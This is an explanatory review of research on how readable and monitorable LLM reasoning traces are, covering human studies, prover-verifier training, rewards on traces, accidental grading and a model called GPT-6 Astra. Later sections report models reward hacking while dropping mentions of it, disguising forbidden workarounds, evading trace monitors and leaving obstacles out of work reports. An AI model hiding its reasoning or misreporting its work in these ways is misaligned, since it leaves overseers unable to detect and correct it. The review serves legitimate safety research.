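### Which traces people find clear

The traces that people find clearest are not necessarily the best for training a model. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about which events overlapped in time. They trained each model separately on four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterward, and short traces that a program built by extracting the relevant facts. R1's raw traces led to the highest accuracy in three of the four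 models, while the program's traces were among the least useful.

The researchers then recruited 25 people for each kind of trace and asked them to rate five examples. Participants rated how well they could follow each step on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Kind of trace | Could follow each step | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's raw traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of R1's traces | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterward | 4.28 | 2.92 |
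| Traces built by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

People found R1's traces the most tiring to read, but still rated them slightly above the middle of the scale for being easy to follow. Length may explain much of the pattern. The summaries were limited to 100 words, while R1's traces are often very long, which gives a model more to learn from but also makes them more work to read. The study therefore doesn't show that unclear writing is good for training, which could be tested by comparing clear and unclear traces of the same length.

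A different layout can also improve readers' ratings of a trace. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted models to divide their reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a goal, its assumptions and a result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it relied on. They rated this version more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace, and the models' accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same. Higher ratings don't necessarily mean that readers understood the reasoning better.

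### Which step led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested understanding more directly. In traces by R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for 15 grade-school math problems, they removed one sentence at a time, left the rest in place, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on the original one.

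Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence.

On average, participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The best score was 48 percent. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40 percent of the time.

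One problem shows why the test was so hard. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts to write about what it should find first. A reader might reasonably choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the distance, but removing that sentence makes little difference, presumably because the distance is still in the original problem.

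Someone who chooses the restatement understands where the 60 meters came from but fails to predict what the model would write after a deletion. Levy and colleagues argue that readers need to identify such influences before they can treat a trace as an explanation of the model's process. Their results are good evidence that readers can't do this by intuition, but weaker evidence that readers misunderstand the trace's argument, because a deletion can change what the model writes next without changing its method or answer. A test based on deletions that change the final answer would be closer to what most readers want to know.

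Participants scored 37.8 percent on R1's traces and 20.9 percent, below chance, on Qwen3's. R1's traces may be easier to interpret, but there were only about 25 questions per model. The statistical test accounted for differences between participants but not between questions, so a few unusually hard questions could explain much of the gap.

### Finding mistakes

A reader who can't reconstruct the model's process might still spot a bad step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They kept only the problems GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then added one mistake to some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for mistakes and later chose their favorite format. The table leaves out two formats that few people preferred.

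| Format | People who preferred it | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People slightly preferred solutions that began with a plan, but they found mistakes far more reliably in solutions written as plain steps. They most often named solutions split into a series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, although they raised the most false alarms with that format.

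The differences in false alarms may be due to chance, because each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study. That gave at most 50 judgments per format, divided between correct and faulty solutions. The gap between 95.5 and 57.1 percent is less likely to be due to chance, but each person saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct version could have revealed the mistake in a faulty one.

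The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps, whereas R1 averages well over a thousand tokens even on grade-school problems. Lim and colleagues therefore tested explanations closer to a finished answer than to a raw trace. Readers might have much more trouble finding one bad step among dozens of repeated checks.

Interactive displays seem to help people check reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people correctly judged whether reasoning was sound 73.5 percent of the time with plain text and 85.6 percent with an interactive graph. They located the faulty step 66.1 percent of the time with text and 85.2 percent with the graph. These results are compatible with those of Lim and colleagues, whose formats added structure but gave readers no way to explore it. Extra structure may help only when it reduces the work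 of checking.

### Whether traces earn too much trust

DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's conversational style might create unwarranted trust. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied trust in traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high-school graduates to judge whether R1's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The participants knew some science and mathematics but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

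| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this for raw traces, which made people more likely to accept correct answers but no more likely to accept wrong ones. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

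The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong. Suppose a share a of the model's answers is correct, and people accept a share c of the correct answers and w of the wrong ones. Then

false trust = (1 − a)w ÷ [(1 − a)w + ac]

In the study, where half the answers were correct, false trust was 47.3 percent when people saw only the answer and 41.9 percent when they also saw the trace. If the model were right 90 percent of the time and people behaved the same way, the figures would be about 9.1 and 7.4 percent. By this measure, the traces slightly reduced false trust.

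The traces still gave little protection, because people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Arguments for and against the answer reduced that share by only about seven percentage points, to 46.9 percent. Participants probably didn't read the traces closely, because the whole study was supposed to take about 20 minutes, which left two or three minutes per problem.

Whether people found a trace helpful was a poor indicator of whether the answer was right. They accepted 86.7 percent of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, but only 35.6 percent when they said it hadn't. Their judgments were right 55.8 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 66.7 percent of the time when they didn't. A confusing trace may be a useful warning, perhaps because models write messier traces on problems they have trouble solving.

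The study did not vary the tone of the traces, so it can't test DeepSeek's concern about style. *Watching AI Think* (2026) comes closer to testing it. Participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thinking, expert-sounding thinking or none. Trust and perceived empathy differed significantly between the groups. But personal problems have no single correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the chatbot too much. Giving readers the same R1 traces in conversational and impersonal wording would test how tone affects their judgments.

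### Training a model to be easy to check

In July 2024, two months before the release of o1, OpenAI researchers reported that training only for correct answers could make a model's solutions harder to check (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct.

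As this training progressed, people given 45 seconds to check each of the model's solutions became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. The training included a small KL penalty, but this evidently didn't keep the text readable. The result supports the view that reasoning text can drift from human writing when training rewards only the answer, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

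To counter the effect, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models in alternation. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. On some attempts the prover had a "helpful" role and was trained to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while on others it had a "sneaky" role and was trained to get incorrect solutions accepted. The researchers then used the sneaky attempts to train the next verifier, which had to learn to catch subtler mistakes.

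Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts in the same role at that problem. The helpful prover's reward was

- s, if the solution was correct and s was above zero
- −s, if the solution was wrong and s was above zero
- −1, if s was zero or less

A correct solution that the verifier scored 0.8 above average earned 0.8, and an equally convincing wrong one earned −0.8. A correct solution that the verifier found less convincing than average earned −1, which was less than the wrong one earned. Training therefore pushed the prover strongly toward solutions the verifier could recognize as correct. A reward that put correctness first made training less effective.

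After several rounds, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training. The prover had also become more accurate, but it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing budget, but training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to check.

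These results concern solutions written for a reader, not separate reasoning traces. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting a model reason however it likes and then write a proof that people can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes a similar approach, using one model to solve the problem and training a second to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. The translations improved legibility without lowering accuracy, but the researchers haven't yet measured the benefit to people. Even if readers find the translation easy to check, the original reasoning may be as hard to follow as before.

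### Models as substitute readers

Researchers often test traces on models because testing them on people is slow and expensive. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined whether small models could use larger models' traces. They took 84,396 traces from 12 open models, cut them at many points, and asked a weaker model to continue from each partial trace and answer the question. The questions came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a law-school admission test.

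A trace's score was the weaker model's average accuracy across all the points where the trace was cut. If the weaker model answered correctly 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time at four evenly spaced cuts, the score would be 60 percent. A trace that explains each step early scores well, while one that skips steps may help the weaker model little until the answer appears.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its traces ranked eleventh for helping weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues see this as a sign that strong, efficient models write traces that weaker ones can't use. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third for usefulness, and across all the models, higher accuracy was only weakly associated with less useful traces. Longer traces tended to be more useful, but the rankings stayed broadly similar after the researchers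 adjusted for length.

The researchers also asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct. In mathematics, when traces were easier to continue, a larger share of the ones the weak models flagged as wrong really were wrong. In science, this relationship disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. A weak model can recheck a calculation in a trace, but it can't confirm a scientific fact it doesn't know, and neither can a person without the relevant training.

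However, model readers and human readers can disagree. R1's traces ranked third for weaker models, but people in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found them harder to follow than any of the alternatives. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But unlike a person, a model can process thousands of repetitive tokens without getting tired or losing its place. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, however, solutions that became easier for a small verifier to check also became easier for people to check. A model reader therefore seems useful for detecting missing steps, but it is a poor measure of how much effort a person would need.

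Researchers also commonly ask a strong model to rate how readable a trace is. According to Roytburg and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues define legibility as whether a person can follow a trace but estimate it with an AI judge, and Jozdien's study used a judge to look for meaningless text. Anthropic's scores for "illegible thinking" also come from a model. Such ratings are good at detecting extreme cases. For example, GPT-4o's scores revealed that a badly configured server was producing gibberish.

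Model judges are less reliable for subtler problems. A judge may understand abbreviations that most people couldn't follow, or fail to notice that a familiar word has a new meaning, such as o3's "watchers". Researchers could check a judge by asking people what selected passages mean and comparing the people's mistakes with the judge's ratings.

### Denser writing in final answers

Even the answers that models write for users may be getting harder to read. Clark and colleagues studied the final replies of 14 models in conversations, coding sessions and essays, but not their reasoning traces. They counted features that earlier research had linked to slower or harder reading, including long strings of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one (a conversation "eating its own tail").

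All nine of the larger, more recent models used lifeless subjects this way more often than people did, and they used more rare combinations of words. However, the human comparison texts were only roughly similar; for example, the researchers compared chatbot conversations with film subtitles.

They also translated each sentence into Japanese and back to compare different wordings of the same content. Most of the difficult features became less common, so simpler wording was usually available. Machine translation tends to make any text plainer, but the Llama models' text changed much less than the larger models', which suggests that translation alone wasn't responsible. The differences were also smaller in essays than in long conversations.

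The researchers did not test whether readers struggled with the text, and they did not follow a long series of models over time. Their results for one pair of models point toward clearer writing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower for difficulty than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered several measures in conversations, coding sessions and essays.

Dense writing can also save readers time. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with versions rewritten by language models. The rewrites conveyed similar information in fewer words, and their predicted reading time was shorter overall but longer per word. The more a model shortened a text, the more the predicted time per word tended to rise.

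## How developers' choices keep traces close to human prose or let them depart

Traces may stay human-like through reinforcement learning without intervention, or only because developers keep restoring that style. Models tend to write in ordinary language partly because of pretraining. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this tendency a "natural language prior". Developers also affect the style, sometimes by accident, when they choose which traces a model imitates, let a reward depend on the trace, or train the model's final answers.

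### The traces a model starts from

DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's traces before R1 imitated them. Alibaba filtered the traces it used to start Qwen's training, removing incomprehensible text among other things, according to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers came next and plausibly used most of the computing power spent after pretraining. The filter gave the model readable traces to start from, but it could not keep the model's own traces readable during that much further training.

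New models can also learn from older ones. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the output of earlier models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Anthropic has said that it stopped training directly on traces as of Claude 4.5, but that it still used earlier models' traces as a starting point for later models. That fits Schoen's suggestion that Claude's clear English is partly inherited.

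A model trained on its predecessors' outputs can also inherit their faults. Redwood Research worries that new models may learn to leave out the same things as their predecessors, and that this will be hard to correct when flawed models have produced much of the training data. A reader commenting on the review suggested that imitation might also teach a model that its traces should look nice, even if the traces it copied were candid.

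A readable inheritance doesn't guarantee readable traces, however, as the dense notation of Claude Mythos 5 shows.

### Why rewarding readable traces can backfire

Rewarding readability would be the simplest way to keep traces readable, but OpenAI has a policy against putting direct pressure on traces. In March 2025 it recommended against training them to sound nice. One reader commenting on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* worried that other developers might ignore this advice because users may like pleasant traces. The reader thought business customers might still prefer accurate traces, which help them notice when a model has misunderstood an instruction.

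OpenAI gave its reasons in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025. Monitoring traces for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers, but changes in training methods, data or scale could make it less effective. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* repeated OpenAI's commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. It is unclear how the commitment applies to imitation, such as the fine-tuning on traces in o3's safety training.

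Outcome-based training doesn't score the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that a trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave. One argument against rewarding traces is that it gives the model an incentive to leave these things out.

Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly in 40 percent of attempts, or pass the tests every time with a forbidden shortcut. Passing earns a reward of 1, and a grader subtracts 0.2 whenever the trace mentions the shortcut. Honest attempts then earn 0.4 on average, shortcuts that the trace mentions earn 0.8, and shortcuts that it doesn't mention earn 1. The developers wanted to discourage the shortcut, but this reward mainly discourages mentioning it, so the traces will look better but contain less information.

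Google observed this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. During training with pressure on the trace, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while words related to hacking fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without access to the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions, although the trace still mentioned most hacks at the end.

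Some rewards on traces may be harmless or even useful. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* argues that the outcome depends on whether the rewards for the trace and the answer favor the same reasoning. If a model has to track a series of coin flips, for example, rewarding it for writing down each state could help it get the answer right. The two rewards conflict when the model is penalized for writing down reasoning it needs for its answer. This framework predicted the results of experiments on coin flips and on monitoring code for hidden backdoors. It also suggests that DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language was fairly safe, because that reward didn't penalize any particular idea.

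Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for traces that are informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the trace

If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, there is one bit of uncertainty about which it will give. A trace provides that full bit of information if it always reveals which answer is coming, and none if it reads the same either way, even if it is polished.

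Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tested the reward on three models whose earlier training had made their traces less useful for monitoring, for example by compressing them. Monitoring improved in all three. But a trace written in a private code could also predict the output well, so this reward may keep traces useful to a monitor without keeping them easy for people to read.

### Accidental rewards and spillover

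Developers can also put pressure on traces by mistake. During some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the language models that graded attempts could see the traces. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's report on this, puts the affected share at 1.5 percent of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect such exposure automatically. Anthropic made a similar mistake after it had stopped deliberately training on traces. According to Redwood's review, the exposure rate was 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

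OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had little effect. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores (measures of how well a monitor can detect certain behavior) stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score. In separate experiments, various amounts of deliberate pressure did not substantially change the trace properties that OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents had.

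Redwood Research mostly agreed, but pointed out that these checks could miss a narrow change. Suppose a model mentions a worrying goal in 0.1 percent of the traces the grader sees, and the grader penalizes only those traces. With 1.5 percent of attempts exposed, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3 percent chance that the exposure had suppressed mentions of such goals or other concerning things.

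Training only the final answers can also change the traces, because the same network writes both. Researchers call this spillover. If a developer rewards polite, well-organized answers, the model may start to write polite, well-organized traces. Schoen suspects that spillover has affected all of Anthropic's models, which could help explain why Claude's traces are so readable.

Redwood Research thinks spillover and inheritance may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Policies against training on traces are therefore less reassuring than they sound, because a developer could keep every grader from seeing the traces and still pass on an earlier model's style, or teach a new style through the final answers.

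### Changing the style on request

People can easily write in lowercase or avoid a particular word when asked, but until recently reasoning models could rarely do this in their traces. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence. The models complied in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of traces. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

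Larger models followed these instructions somewhat better, but all the models got worse as they reasoned for longer. In one small Olmo 3 model, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. OpenAI considered the low scores reassuring, since a model that can't change the style of its trace may also be unable to disguise its reasoning. The company acknowledged that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

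One possible reason is that outcome-based training doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its trace. The comparison with people also needs care, because OpenAI didn't test people. They can easily write a finished paragraph without the word "chromosome", but would find it harder to avoid the word while thinking aloud about a genetics problem. A think-aloud study with the same instructions would be a fairer comparison.

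Newer models are less limited in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares compliance in traces of similar length, because longer traces are harder to control. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

In one physics problem, the models had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction in clipped English ("Need solve. Need perhaps no analysis?") and didn't follow it. Astra wrote its whole calculation in alternating letters and got the right answer.

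This ability increased markedly in Astra during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI was still investigating why, but was fairly confident that the cause was not significant direct grading of traces, and quite confident that it was not a change to the model's architecture. A Google model may have had the ability earlier. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model, but nobody noticed at first because the test didn't exist when Google released the model.

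These results weaken one argument for treating a trace's style as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Ordinary English in a trace was at least a stable feature when models could barely change their style, but it is weaker evidence if a model can write the same calculation in several styles.

### Doing more before writing a token

A model can also depart from human prose by writing less of it. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, the calculation for each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers. To carry a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write a token and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace.

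Recurrent depth changes this by sending the calculation through some of the same layers more than once before the model writes the next token. If all the layers repeat,

depth per token = number of layers × number of passes

A model with 32 layers used twice has the same depth as one with 64 layers used once. Suppose each use of a layer could do one step of a 640-step calculation. A model with a depth of 64 would need ten rounds and have to write at least nine tokens between them, while one with a depth of 128 would need five rounds and at least four tokens. Real models don't divide their work this neatly, but greater depth lets them do more computation before writing a token.

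In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the technique as covering part of the architecture and reducing the computing power needed for each prompt. Some safety researchers feared a move toward "neuralese", reasoning inside the model in a form people can't read. Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence.

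If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down long calculations. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that total depth matters much more than whether the layers repeat. But a reply in the post's discussion gives one reason for extra concern about looping. Making an ordinary model deeper makes its pretraining slower and more expensive, whereas developers might train a looped model with few passes and add more afterward.

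How much a model can do without a trace also depends on more than its depth. OpenAI found that Astra could complete far more tasks without one than earlier models could, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of the tasks it could complete this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. A depth at most twice GPT-4's seems unlikely to explain all of this improvement, so Astra probably also does more with each layer.

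Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined these causes more broadly in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published on November 10. They studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect a model's ability to reason without a trace and its ability to control the trace's style. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a trace, as did lower perplexity (better text prediction) in the base model. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control of the trace's style.

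Wang and colleagues concluded that traces will become harder to use for monitoring as models become more intelligent. They acknowledged that the two abilities are imperfect measures of how usable traces are, since a model that can reason without a trace may still write a full one. The finding about perplexity is hard for developers to act on because predicting text better is the goal of pretraining. Developers can more easily avoid rewarding traces for looking good than avoid building better base models.

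draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity do better without a trace. This pseudonymous writer wants all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Comparisons across released models can't isolate perplexity, however, because newer models usually differ in many other ways too.

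### What Astra's traces leave out

Astra's traces were less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even when nobody asked the model to conceal anything. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's traces being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. The traces had not become a private language, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

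Some differences remained in the longer traces. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to that opinion. In impossible programming tasks, shorter traces often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol's traces more openly described it as a way around the rule. OpenAI found the wording in the shorter traces somewhat more ambiguous but did not consider it proof of deliberate concealment. Each of these traces could look normal to a reader who didn't know what the researchers had changed or forbidden.

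Astra's final answers, by contrast, sometimes became more informative. They mentioned the patient's opinion, and the hints in a set of science questions, more often than Sol's did. A monitor given only actions and answers therefore did better with Astra on average, though some of that improvement came from flaws in the tests.

The causes are still uncertain. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, not to recurrent depth or direct pressure on traces. The paper adds that the pretraining data may now include many accounts of AI companies monitoring traces, a possible cause that OpenAI didn't address. Pretraining two otherwise identical models, one without those accounts, would show whether they matter.

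OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Mowshowitz expects that trace monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most. A result from some tests is not enough to support that prediction, and Mowshowitz accepts that monitors who see both traces and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

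The trend also appears outside OpenAI's own tests. On December 2, the UK AI Security Institute reported on its pre-release testing of leading models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Outsiders still can't follow these changes closely. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, including how natural and how faithful their models' traces are, and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each leave out at least one. In September, OpenAI promised not to accept further declines in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behavior carries over to new situations. The Astra card does not specify the limit.
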